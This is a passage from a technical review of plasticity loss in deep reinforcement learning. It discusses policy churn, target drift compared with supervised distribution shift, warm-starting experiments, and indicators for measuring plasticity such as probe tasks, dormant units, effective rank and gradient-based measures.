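Schaul and colleagues tested whether visitation shift or target drift causes this churn. They trained Double DQN normally for 50 million frames and then continued under altered conditions. Churn stayed high when they fixed the data distribution, and it stayed at a similar level when they replaced the bootstrap targets with observed returns. In these experiments, churn fell by a large amount only when they made the trainable part of the network linear. Their explanation is that noisy updates to a deep network shift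 its predictions in all states at once, and where two actions have nearly equal values, a small shift is enough to swap their ranking. Consistent with this, a training method that widens the gaps between action values reduced churn substantially.

So most churn doesn't mean that the agent has moved along the value-improvement path. A 10% change in greedy actions also doesn't mean a 10% change in values, because switching between two actions with nearly equal values barely affects the maximum in the Q-learning target. In Catch, a toy game small enough to solve exactly, churn late in training was concentrated in states where the choice of action made no difference to the optimal value.

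Churn does affect the data, however. In many games Double DQN learned well without random exploration, apparently because the greedy policy changed fast enough to try a variety of actions. Letting the slowly updated target network choose the actions, which removes most of the churn from behaviour, sometimes lowered scores. Removing both this churn and random exploration made performance collapse in most games. Far less churn than actually occurs seems to be enough, since choosing actions with a copy of the network refreshed about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit.

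### Feedback between value changes and policy changes

Tang and Berseth argue that unintended changes in values and in the policy can amplify each other. In an actor-critic method such as SAC, an update to the critic also shifts its values for states outside the batch. The actor then learns from the shifted values, and its own update changes its actions in other states too. Those actions determine the next-state values in the critic's targets, so the error carries into the next critic update. In DQN the loop is shorter because the policy simply picks the highest-valued action. In simplified Atari games, they found that the share of states whose greedy action had changed grew with more updates and exceeded 20% within 20 updates.

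Their remedy, CHAIN, penalizes changes to the network's outputs on a second batch of data, separate from the training batch. With PPO networks four times the usual width, the penalty raised the average return from 3,014 to 4,917 on a simulated four-legged robot (Ant) and from 2,998 to 4,831 on a humanoid. Lowering the learning rate was less reliable. Dividing it by ten cut the returns of TD3, another actor-critic method, by about two-thirds on both tasks tested, although halving it helped Double DQN on both games tested.

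These gains show that unintended changes can be harmful, but they are weaker evidence that changes in the values and the policy amplify each other. Tang and Berseth also tried the penalty on IQL, an algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset and trains its value networks without using the policy, so changes in the policy cannot affect the values. Penalising changes in either the values or the policy still raised the average score on five of six maze tasks, though some of the gains were smaller than the noise. Part of CHAIN's benefit must come from something other than mutual amplification. Tang and Berseth derive how one update biases the next, but they leave a theory of the long-run effect to future work.

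In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that churn grew worse as agents facing changing tasks lost plasticity. They attribute this to a gradual fall in the rank of the empirical neural tangent kernel. When the rank is low, the gradients for different inputs point in only a few independent directions, so the network has fewer ways to adjust its predictions. Reducing churn helped prevent the fall in rank and improved learning, which is better evidence that churn plays a causal role than the association alone. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* (2026) also addresses churn and falling rank, but changes the network instead of the loss. Its layers blend a learned pathway with a fixed one that has no trainable weights.

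In these studies of continual learning the task changes, which adds a source of non-stationarity that an agent in a fixed environment does not face. Their results also seem to conflict with those of Lyle and colleagues from 2022 on single Atari games, where the rank of the updates rose when rewards were frequent. The two groups measured different matrices in different settings, so both findings may be right, but training on moving targets does not always reduce rank.

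## How the shift differs from distribution shift in supervised learning

Both visitation shift and target drift have counterparts in supervised learning, where the usual way to classify a shift is to ask which part of the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y has changed. That distribution splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
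|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input is, p(x) | The labels that go with each input | A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to label cartoons |
| Label shift | How common each label is, p(y) | The inputs that go with each label | Pneumonia rises from 0.1% of patients to 5% |
| Concept shift | The labels that go with each input, p(y\|x) | Often p(x) | The usual word for a soft drink differs between regions |

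The cartoons and soft drinks come from a textbook chapter, Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) use the pneumonia example in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They point out that label shift also changes how likely each label is for a given input. Suppose that 90% of patients with pneumonia cough and 10% of other patients do. When pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5% of patients, the chance that a coughing patient has it rises from 0.9% to 32%, even though the disease causes the same symptoms as before.

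Some writers use "concept drift" for concept shift alone, but *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses it for any change in the joint distribution. In that paper, "virtual drift" means a change in p(x) and "real drift" means a change in p(y|x).

For a value network, the input is a state and action, and the label is the bootstrap target. Visitation shift is therefore covariate shift, and target drift is concept shift, also called real drift. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) make the same division in their survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calling the two input and target non-stationarity. Label shift has no close counterpart, because it would require the distribution of inputs for each target value to stay fixed while some target values became more common, and nothing in temporal-difference learning keeps that distribution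 fixed.

Target drift is an unusual kind of concept shift because the environment stays the same. If people change the word they use for a soft drink, someone has to collect new labels for a supervised classifier, but an agent can relabel its whole replay buffer by computing new targets.

The framework for drift detection also classifies drift by speed as abrupt, incremental, or gradual, and a single DQN-style agent can show all three. Copying the weights into the target network every few thousand updates makes the targets change abruptly. Updating the target network as a moving average makes them change incrementally. A replay buffer makes visitation shift gradual in the framework's sense, because old and new data coexist while the new data slowly replace the old.

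### A learner that changes its own data

In the pneumonia example the classifier has no influence on the outbreak, while an agent's own learning changes its data. But supervised models can also change their data once people act on their predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this *Performative Prediction*. For example, if a bank's model predicts a high risk of default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper's notation, deploying a model with weights θ results in a distribution D(θ) of inputs and outcomes. When the bank retrains on D(θ) and deploys the new model, it changes the data again.

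"Performative Prediction" gives a simple example. An input x is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts that an event will happen with probability ½ + θx. The actual probability is ½ + (b + cθ)x, where c measures how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. Each time the model is retrained on the resulting data, θ becomes b + cθ. If b = 0.1, c = 0.3 and θ starts at 0, its next values are 0.1, 0.13, 0.139 and 0.142, and it converges to b/(1 − c), or about 0.143. Bootstrap targets with a constant reward converge by the same rule, with the reward in place of b and the discount factor γ in place of c.

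At that limit the model is accurate on the data it produces, but a model with θ = 0.25 has a lower average squared error. It predicts a probability of 75% for x = +1 when the real one is 67.5%, but it also makes the outcome less random, which more than offsets the inaccuracy. Retraining does not find this solution because each round holds the data fixed, much as the stop-gradient holds the bootstrap target fixed.

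Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere, so that it has a single minimum) and the data depend weakly enough on the model. Their proof uses the same fixed-point theorem as the proof that exact policy evaluation converges. They also show that if the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½ and 1 whenever it predicts less, retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Greedy policies have a similar discontinuity, as in the two-state example, where the data changed suddenly once the agent preferred to go right.

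Perdomo and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a case of performative prediction in which D(θ) is the distribution of visited states and actions. This fits visitation shift well, except that performative prediction assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. A replay buffer breaks this assumption because its contents depend on many earlier policies. The comparison fits target drift less well. The bank's prediction changes the borrower's actual chance of default, but under a fixed policy a bootstrap target can change while the true value stays the same.

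A learner that changes its own data will not necessarily lose plasticity. With a strongly convex loss, retraining on a given dataset reaches the same solution from any starting weights, so training on earlier data does not affect the result. Perdomo and colleagues used such a loss in their simulations, where a regularised logistic regression predicted loan defaults. When applicants responded strongly to the model, retraining did not converge, but the model could still fit each new dataset as well as a newly initialised model could. Earlier data can do lasting harm only if the result of training depends on the starting weights, as it often does in deep networks.

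### Starting from old weights

In the standard account of distribution shift, a model is trained and then used on different data. Lipton and colleagues keep their pneumonia classifier fixed and ask whether it is still accurate. A value network must keep learning while its data change, so the state of its weights matters as well as its current accuracy.

Supervised models also continue training on new data in practice. For slow changes, *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping the existing weights and making a few updates on the new data. Ash and Adams (2019) tested a version of this in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. They trained image classifiers to convergence on a random half of a dataset, then continued training them on the whole dataset. They compared these with freshly initialised networks trained on the whole dataset. The table shows the accuracy of both groups on held-out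 images, using the Adam optimiser.

| Model and dataset | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-100 | 10.2% | 9.9% |

ResNet-18 is a standard 18-layer image network, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Warm-starting barely reduced the test accuracy of logistic regression, whose loss is convex. It reduced the deep networks' test accuracy by several percentage points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two harder datasets, even though warm-started and fresh networks fitted the training images equally well.

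None of the shifts in the taxonomy occurred here, because both halves came from the same distribution and no label changed. The only difference was that the network had first fitted a smaller sample. A few epochs (passes through the data) on the half-sized dataset were enough to cause damage. When Ash and Adams added CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time, the gap grew as more data arrived. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but those networks took about as long to train as fresh ones, and their final weights correlated little with their initial weights.

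A replay buffer also starts small and grows, so a value network can easily overfit its early data. But Ash and Adams found harm to accuracy on unseen images, and their networks could still fit new data. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) distinguish these problems in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*. They use "loss of plasticity" for a declining ability to reduce the training loss and "primacy bias" for early data that impair later generalisation. Other researchers count both as plasticity loss. Under the narrower definition, warm-starting is evidence that a network's history affects its later performance, but not that the network has lost plasticity.

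### Ten classes of images and a thousand bad epochs

Igl and colleagues designed a supervised experiment to imitate the changing data of reinforcement learning. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 epochs. They altered the training data in one of three ways for the first 1,000 epochs, then trained every network on the full dataset with correct labels for the last 1,500.

In the first version, training began with a small fraction of the images and the rest arrived at a constant rate, to imitate an agent that gradually reaches new states. Images were repeated to keep the number of updates per epoch the same. In the second, every image began with a wrong label, and a constant number of labels were corrected after each epoch, to imitate a value network with consistent errors. The third was similar, except that the wrong labels were redrawn every epoch, to imitate errors that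 fluctuate.

| First 1,000 epochs | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, redrawn each epoch | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels, corrected gradually | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Growing dataset | 0.18% | 23.4% |

The differences in training error are well within the reported uncertainty of about 0.1 points. Test error stayed higher in all three altered versions, and it had levelled off by the end, so a longer final phase would probably not have closed the gap. The growing dataset did the most harm even though all its labels were correct. This doesn't establish that visitation shift is worse than target drift in reinforcement learning, because the three alterations were not matched in severity, and Igl and colleagues were not trying to separate the effects of different kinds of shift.

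A follow-up experiment trained networks for 700 epochs on altered data and then for 800 on the full dataset. The researchers measured how useful the features from the first phase were by freezing them and training only a new final layer on the correct data. Features that reached about 30% test accuracy did little harm to the final network, while those that reached about 60% did much more. Igl and colleagues conclude that networks keep old features that are useful but not ideal, which they call legacy features. They also argue that dead units can't be the main reason for the poor generalisation, since the networks with the least useful early features recovered well.

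If the same is true of value networks, ordinary training would be unfavourable, because successive value functions resemble each other and features learned for one will often be moderately useful for the next. Benchmarks that assign completely new random labels would then miss part of the problem, because features that fit one random labelling are of little use for the next.

### Labels that come from a network

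Bootstrap targets contain the learner's own errors. Self-distillation also uses a network's outputs as targets, but for a second network with the same architecture. Igl and colleagues used the poorly generalising networks from their CIFAR-10 experiment as teachers. They trained freshly initialised students for 1,000 epochs on the classes the teachers predicted for the training images, instead of the true labels. The students reached the same test accuracy as networks trained on unaltered data from the start.

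So a network can learn from another network's labels without being harmed, and the changing data damaged the teachers' features but not their outputs on the training images. This is a weak test of whether wrong labels are harmful, though, because the teachers misclassified only about 0.2% of those images, while early bootstrap targets are mostly wrong.

Self-distillation also lacks the feedback of temporal-difference learning. The teacher is frozen, so its labels stay the same while the student trains. If each student became the next teacher, the labels would change between generations, and many generations can reduce the rank of the features. The process would still have no rewards to correct the labels.

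### Targets that grow

Values never decrease along a value-improvement path. Klein and colleagues point out that if rewards are positive, an agent that keeps improving will face larger and larger targets. In the Atari game Seaquest, the rewards also grow as the game progresses, unless the algorithm clips them. By contrast, randomly reassigned CIFAR-10 labels have the same range as before and no overall trend.

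This difference has exceptions on both sides. A supervised model that forecasts prices during inflation also has targets that rise, and better policies don't always have values of larger magnitude. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, with γ = 0.99. A policy that never reaches the goal has a value of −100, and one that reaches it in ten steps has a value of about −9.6. The better policy has a higher value, but its magnitude is about ten times smaller. If the network's first predictions are close to 0, the targets also change direction during training, falling while the network learns how bad the initial policy is and rising later as the policy improves.

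### Retraining from scratch

Ash and Adams could avoid the damage by discarding the old network and training a new one on all the data. This takes more computation, but the data are available. Igl and colleagues argue that retraining from scratch is infeasible in reinforcement learning, because even off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning need data close to what the current policy would produce. Without other help, a new network would start with a poor policy, collect data from the states that policy reaches, and have to go through a similar sequence of targets again.

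Another difference, noted by Dabney and colleagues, is that a supervised learner has samples of the function it is meant to learn, whereas an agent has no samples of the optimal value function. The best available estimates of that function usually come from the trained network itself, whose features may be damaged.

Keeping the old network for a while makes retraining possible. It can continue to choose actions while a new network learns using its outputs as labels, as in the CIFAR-10 self-distillation test. Igl and colleagues based their training method, ITER, on this idea. The difference from supervised learning is therefore that good data depend on a policy that must be preserved or relearned. Klein and colleagues also report that agents that learn passively from another policy's data tend to perform worse, so the new network may do worse when it takes control.

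### Shift imposed from outside

Many studies of plasticity loss add changes that the agent did not cause. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made one agent play a fixed cycle of Atari games, switching games every 20 million frames. The agent was Rainbow, which combines DQN with several later improvements. It kept its weights and replay buffer at each switch.

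When Rainbow played five games in turn, it did fairly well on its first visit to each. On later visits to most games it learned more slowly and usually ended with a worse policy, and in some cases it stopped improving altogether. Forgetting alone would not explain this, because an agent that had forgotten everything but could still learn as well as before would match its first-visit performance. Abbas and colleagues used the first-visit scores as the baseline instead of running an agent with repeated resets. They averaged only five runs, some of their experiments took 50 days, and they say the results demonstrate that such failures can happen.

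The network's weights changed less on each successive visit to the game Alien, even though the loss remained high. The gradients shrank, and fewer units were active. These are signs that the network was losing its ability to train, whereas the networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments still fitted their training data almost perfectly.

Switching games changes the images, the rules and the scale of the rewards, while the agent's learning causes visitation shift and target drift within each game. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the decline would happen in one unchanging game. Abbas and colleagues also tried a milder change, cycling through different modes of a single game. In Breakout, performance fell over successive visits, particularly in modes that gave the player new ways to control the ball. In Freeway, the agent recovered faster on later visits and exceeded its earlier scores,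 and in Space Invaders it kept performing well in all modes but one.

Sudden task switches may also exaggerate plasticity loss. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) varied how abruptly one supervised task replaced the next. Some experiments blended the old and new images or labels, and others mixed examples from both tasks in changing proportions. Gradual changes substantially reduced plasticity loss across four benchmarks. Liu and Mou argue that a small change in the task moves the minimum of the loss only slightly, so the weights remain close enough to follow it, while a sudden change can leave them near a poor solution. Their proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex around each minimum and that each small change deforms it in a simple way.

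One of the blending methods may help for another reason. It moves each label from the old class to an equal mixture of all classes and only then to the new class, so the network can unlearn the old labels before it learns the new ones. This explanation doesn't apply to mixing examples from both tasks, which is also the method most like a replay buffer.

Gradual change can still be harmful. Igl and colleagues changed their CIFAR-10 training data by a small amount after every epoch for 1,000 epochs, and test accuracy was lower than when the data stayed fixed. This is compatible with Liu and Mou's finding, because they compared gradual change with abrupt change rather than with no change.

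### Supervised stand-ins for reinforcement learning

Igl and colleagues used image classification because changing one part of a reinforcement-learning agent usually changes others. If researchers alter the targets, for example, the agent may explore differently and collect different data. In image classification, researchers can choose exactly what changes and when, and finish training every network on identical data. Any remaining difference between the networks must come from their earlier training. These experiments are good evidence that a temporary change in the data can do lasting harm to a deep network, even if the change is gradual and the final data are perfect.

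Supervised benchmarks are less informative about the size of plasticity loss in a value network. Most of those in the survey by Klein and colleagues are classification tasks that shuffle pixels, shuffle or corrupt labels, or restrict the amount of data. Value networks usually learn by regression, and their targets can grow. One benchmark in the survey addresses this difference by using large, oscillating regression targets.

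The kind of label change also matters. Klein and colleagues cite an argument by Elsayed and Mahmood that a network can in theory adapt to new labels by changing only its output layer. This is true if an experimenter swaps the labels for cats and dogs, because the features that separate them remain just as useful. It may not be true of a value function when the policy changes, because features that suit one policy's values may not suit the next policy's.

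The largest omission from the supervised experiments is feedback from the network's errors to its later training data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the images and labels follow the same schedule no matter how badly the network generalises. If a value network generalises badly to a new state, it computes worse bootstrap targets for the states before it, and the agent may act on those errors and collect worse data. Supervised experiments could therefore understate the harm. They could also overstate it, because they measure accuracy on held-out images, while an agent in a single Atari game is usually tested on the same game it trained on.

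## What plasticity loss is and how it is measured

Researchers measure plasticity by giving a copy of the network a new fitting problem, called a probe task, and recording how well it fits after a fixed amount of training. The network has lost plasticity if it fits the task less well than it would have at initialisation. A drop in game score or test accuracy doesn't measure plasticity directly because it can have many causes.

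### The definition and the probe

In their 2023 study, Lyle and colleagues define the plasticity of a network with weights θ as

P(θ) = b − E( ℓ(θ\*) )

Here ℓ is the loss on a randomly drawn probe task, θ\* is the weights the optimiser reaches from θ in a fixed number of steps, and E is the average over probe tasks. The baseline b is the loss of a trivial solution. For regression, it is the variance of the targets, which is the squared error of always predicting their mean. The change in plasticity after t steps of training is P(θₜ) − P(θ₀), which is negative if plasticity has declined.

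Suppose the baseline is 0.5, a fresh network reduces the probe loss to 0.05, and a trained one reduces it only to 0.30. Plasticity has fallen from 0.45 to 0.20, a change of −0.25. The baseline cancels in the subtraction, but the optimiser, the number of steps and the choice of probe tasks all affect the result. Klein and colleagues generalise the definition to a sequence of tasks, with optional interventions such as resets, and compare the network with a fresh one on the last task only.

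To measure plasticity during training, Lyle and colleagues pause the agent every 5,000 steps. They draw ten random target functions and train a copy of the network on each for 2,000 steps, using the agent's own optimiser and inputs from its replay buffer. They record the final losses, then resume normal training from the saved weights. They chose 2,000 steps because a fresh network can solve the task in that time.

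Each target function has the form

g(x) = a + sin( 10⁵ f(x; ω) )

where f(x; ω) is the output of a randomly initialised network. Because of the factor of 100,000, a difference of only 0.00003 in that output moves the sine through almost half a cycle. Similar inputs therefore get unrelated targets, and the network has to learn them more or less one by one. Lyle and colleagues wanted a probe that assumes nothing about which targets may come next, and they acknowledge that other probes could give different numbers. Real value functions are much smoother, so a network could do badly on this probe and still keep up with its own bootstrap targets.

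The offset a is the network's mean prediction. Suppose a trained agent's predictions average 50. If the probe targets were centred on 0, the trained network would start with a squared error of at least 2,500, while a fresh network would start at about 0.5. The trained network would use much of its allotted training just to lower its output, and would look less plastic only because it had been trained on a game with large rewards.

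Centring on the mean doesn't remove the whole difference. If the predictions also vary between states with a standard deviation of 10, the starting loss is still about 100. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments*, therefore centre each target on the network's own prediction for that input:

y = f(x; θ) + sin(ε), with ε drawn at random between 0 and 2π

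The starting loss is now about 0.5 whatever the network has learned. Plasticity is defined as the fraction of this loss that training removes, with the occasional negative value clipped to 0. This makes checkpoints from different stages of training easier to compare. But the network now only has to perturb its old predictions. In the original probe it also has to erase them, which a value network may need to do when the policy changes.

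*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of fraction for a new supervised task and calls it the k-step gain, where k is the number of gradient steps. Dividing by the starting loss is fairer to a network that already does well on the new task and so has little room to improve. It can also rank networks in the opposite order from their final losses. A network that goes from a loss of 1.0 to 0.2 removes 80% of it, while one that goes from 0.1 to 0.05 removes only 50% but ends with the better fit. The two rankings mostly agree in Bordne and Biedenkapp's probe, because every network starts from about the same loss.

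Two findings complicate the comparison with a fresh network. On two supervised benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found that the gain rose early in training before it declined, perhaps because the first tasks helped with later ones. A network can therefore lose much of its peak plasticity before it falls below its initial level. Lyle and colleagues plotted the probe losses of a convolutional network step by step and found that later checkpoints improved more slowly but did not level off at a high loss. When this happens, the measured decline depends on the probe's budget, and a longer probe might show a smaller decline.

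### Problems that resemble plasticity loss

Catastrophic forgetting is a loss of performance on old tasks after training on new ones. Resetting all of a network's weights causes complete forgetting, but it gives the network the plasticity of a fresh one. Plasticity loss can also occur without forgetting, because a network that can no longer change its weights keeps its performance on old tasks but can't learn new ones.

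Ash and Adams's warm-started image classifiers fitted their training images well but generalised poorly to new ones. A probe with random targets can't detect this problem, because it measures the fit on the inputs used for training. Lyle and colleagues chose to measure training fit partly because many reinforcement-learning environments have no natural division into training and test data.

A network lacks representational capacity if no setting of its weights would fit the targets. For example, a linear model with two on-off inputs can't learn to detect when exactly one of them is on. It fails equally badly before and after other training, so it has not lost plasticity. Lyle and colleagues describe the opposite case, a network with a billion weights whose units are all saturated. Small changes to the inputs of a saturated unit no longer affect its output. Some setting of the weights would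 fit the targets, but gradient descent can't find it.

Values diverge when bootstrapping makes the predictions grow without limit, as in the two-state example of Asadi and colleagues. Plasticity, measured as a fraction of the starting loss, stays the same in that example because the model is linear. Its kernel never changes, so a gradient step on a new target removes the same fraction of the error as it did at the start.

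In deep networks the two problems can occur together or separately. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC agents on simulated robots and added noise to their observations. On a four-legged running task with strong noise, the Q-values of standard SAC diverged, and most of the runs that failed to learn had also lost nearly all their plasticity. On a humanoid walking task, plasticity fell early in training without a comparable rise in the Q-values. (Whether divergence causes the loss of plasticity is a separate question.)

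Low scores are not a reliable sign of plasticity loss either. On a third, easier task, walker-run, the agents with more plasticity scored slightly worse. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that agents may settle on simple behaviour early on this task, which would reduce their plasticity without hurting their scores.

### Indicators that need no extra training

Running ten probes of 2,000 steps for every 5,000 steps of training takes four times as many steps as the training itself. Many studies therefore use indicators computed from the weights or from a single batch of data. In their paper on *Plasticine*, a software benchmark for this research, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that measuring plasticity accurately is still an open problem and that researchers usually track several indicators together.

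**Dormant units.** Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each unit by comparing its activity with the rest of its layer:

sᵢ = mᵢ / m̄

where mᵢ is the average absolute output of unit i over a batch and m̄ is the average of these numbers across the layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at most a threshold τ. If four units have average outputs of 4, 3, 0.96 and 0.04, the layer average is 2 and the scores are 2, 1.5, 0.48 and 0.02. With τ = 0.1, the last unit is dormant, so the dormant fraction is 25%. With τ = 0, which counts only units that never respond, none is. Sokar and colleagues used both thresholds, so percentages from different experiments aren't always comparable.

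They also ran a test much like a probe, training a DQN network with many dormant units to reproduce the outputs of a well-performing agent. The network got worse as training went on, while a fresh network kept improving. This shows that a network with many dormant units can have lost plasticity, but it doesn't show that dormancy was the cause, because the two networks also differed in other ways.

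Dormancy also misses units that are always on. A ReLU unit that is positive for every input passes on its weighted sum unchanged, so it adds no nonlinearity. In *Load Balancing Neurons*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) instead measure the firing rate, the fraction of inputs for which a unit is active. The rate is near 0 for a dead unit and near 1 for one that is always on. They tested ReDo, a method from Sokar and colleagues that resets dormant units, on a long series of two-class image tasks. ReDo removed most of the dead units, but many other units were active on 75–95% of inputs, and accuracy was lower than with the other remedies they tried.

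**Effective rank.** A network's features for a set of inputs form a matrix with one row per input. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly the features extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Kumar and colleagues define the effective rank as the smallest number of directions whose singular values make up at least 99% of the total. In networks with 512 features trained on fixed Atari datasets, they often found final effective ranks of only 20 to 100.

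The names vary between papers. Yuan and colleagues call Kumar's measure the stable rank and use "effective rank" for one based on entropy. *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning* (2026) uses "stable rank" for a third measure. For singular values of 60, 30, 9.5 and 0.5, the three measures give different results:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Smallest k for which σ₁ + … + σₖ is at least 99% of the total | 3 |
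| exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ ), where pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the total | 2.5 |
| Σ σᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.3 |

The **weight norm** measures the size of a network's weights, usually as the square root of the sum of their squares. A network with a single ReLU unit, an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 4 has a norm of 5, and for positive x it outputs 4 × 3x = 12x. Weights of 30 and 0.4 give the same output but a norm of about 30. The second network is harder to train at the same learning rate, because each step moves its prediction about 36 times as far and can easily overshoot. The weight norm therefore provides information about training that the predictions don't, but the norm at which training suffers depends on the architecture and the optimiser.

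The indicators can also conflict. *PRIME* (2026) compares two methods for training teams of simulated drones. With the standard method, 40–45% of units became dormant, compared with 10–18% with the new one, yet the standard method's features had a higher effective rank (9–10, compared with about 7). The paper attributes this to noisy outputs from dormant units inflating the rank, but does not test this explanation directly.

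### The test on 128 agents

Lyle and colleagues tested whether such indicators can explain plasticity loss. They turned image classification into a set of small reinforcement-learning environments, each with ten states and ten actions. In each state the agent sees a random image from the corresponding class of CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Environment | Reward | Next state |
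|---|---|---|
| True-label | 1 if the action matches the image's class | Random |
| Random-label | The same, but every image has a random class | Random |
| Sparse-reward | 1 only for the correct action in the last state | The next in order after a correct action, otherwise random |

In the true-label and random-label environments, the agent's actions don't affect which images it sees, so the targets drift while the distribution of visited states stays fixed. With γ = 0.99, the optimal value in both is 100 for the correct action and 99 for any other, so the targets must rise a lot while the differences between actions stay small. In the sparse-reward environment, improving the policy also changes how often each state appears.

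The researchers trained 128 DQN agents with different environments, images, optimisers and random seeds, using both fully connected and convolutional networks. During training they recorded each network's plasticity, weight norm, weight rank, feature rank and number of dead units. None of the last four had a consistent relationship with plasticity. Larger weight norms were correlated with more plasticity loss on CIFAR-10 images, but with slightly less on MNIST. The sign of the correlation also depended on the images for weight rank, and on the rewards for feature rank and dead units. All the correlations were weak, and many environments had none.

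Lyle and colleagues argue that a real cause should relate to its effect in the same way in every setting, so a quantity whose correlation changes sign is not a causal factor. The results do rule out using any of these four quantities as a universal measure of plasticity, and they make it very unlikely that any one of them is the whole explanation.

But they don't show that the four quantities never matter. A quantity may be harmful only beyond a threshold. A few dead units may be harmless, but if every unit in a layer is dead, no gradient reaches the layers below it. A second factor that varies with a cause, such as how much of the task each agent has learned, can also hide the cause's effect. And some of the sign changes could be chance. An even split would leave 64 agents for each image dataset, and with that many, two unrelated quantities show a correlation stronger than 0.25 about one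 time in twenty.

Wang and colleagues show by construction that a high rank doesn't guarantee plasticity. A simple case of this kind has 100 inputs, of which 98 each activate a feature of their own and two activate none. The features therefore have a rank of 98 out of 100. The output weights are all 0, so the network predicts 0 everywhere. If the new targets are 0 for the first 98 inputs and 1 and −1 for the other two, the only errors are on the two inputs that activate no features. Every gradient is 0, and the network never learns. A sufficiently wide network with random hidden weights would remove almost all of the loss in one step. The example is artificial, but it shows a weakness of any indicator that ignores the targets, because a network's ability to learn depends partly on them.

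### Indicators based on gradients

Wang and colleagues propose an indicator that does use the targets, called optimisation readiness:

( ‖g‖² / L ) × ( ‖g‖² / E‖ĝ‖² )

Here L is the loss on the new task, g is its gradient over all the data, and ĝ is the gradient from one random batch. The first factor is large if the gradient is large relative to the loss, and the second is close to 1 if different batches give similar gradients. If the loss is 2, ‖g‖² is 4 and the average of ‖ĝ‖² is 16, the factors are 2 and 0.25, and the readiness is 0.5. For a smooth loss and a small enough learning rate, a higher readiness guarantees a larger minimum improvement from the next step.

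The indicators were tested on checkpoints from two series of supervised tasks. One was a regression problem whose inputs changed slowly, and the other shuffled the pixels of the MNIST images differently for each new task. The table shows how often each indicator correctly predicted which of two checkpoints would improve more over 100 gradient steps. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Indicator | Slowly changing regression | Shuffled MNIST |
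|---|---|---|
| Optimisation readiness | 98% | 90% |
| Effective rank (entropy version) | 70% | 87% |
| Rank of the empirical neural tangent kernel | 78% | Not measured |
| Fraction of active units | 68% | 39% |

Effective rank did almost as well as readiness on shuffled MNIST, so an indicator that takes little compute can be useful within one kind of task even though it is unreliable across tasks. On the same images, the checkpoint with more active units usually learned less. Readiness has an advantage in this comparison because it measures the start of the process it predicts. Wang and colleagues did not test readiness in reinforcement learning.

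Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, apply the same idea to individual units. Their indicator, GraMa, has the same form as the dormancy score but replaces a unit's average output with the average size of its gradient:

Gᵢ = gᵢ / ḡ

where gᵢ is the average gradient magnitude at unit i and ḡ is the layer average. A unit counts as inactive if Gᵢ is at most τ. In a plain ReLU network, a unit that never responds also has a gradient of 0 at its weighted sum, so GraMa catches the same dead units.

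The scores differ for other architectures. A tanh unit, whose output lies between −1 and 1, may be stuck at 0.999. Its output is large, so it isn't dormant, but its slope there is only 0.002, so almost no gradient passes through it. Liu and colleagues point to similar problems in networks that merge several branches or normalise their activations. In one such network, trained to make a simulated dog walk, ReDo reset many units that still had large gradients and missed many with small ones. Choosing which units to reset by GraMa instead gave higher returns on all four robot tasks tested with this architecture.

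These results are good evidence that GraMa is better at choosing which units to reset in such networks. They are weaker evidence that it measures plasticity, because Liu and colleagues compared returns and did not run probe tasks. GraMa also uses gradients from the agent's current loss. A unit with a small gradient on the current targets might still have a large one on later targets, which only a probe with new targets would show.

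## Experiments that hold the data or the targets fixed

The claim that changing targets cause plasticity loss in value networks combines four premises:

- Targets change substantially while a temporal-difference learner trains.
- Fitting a sequence of different targets lowers a network's plasticity.
- This happens in real agents as well as in networks that researchers train on artificial sequences.
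- The loss limits what those agents learn.

Each premise needs its own evidence, because a network might face changing targets without losing plasticity, or it might lose plasticity that the agent never needed.

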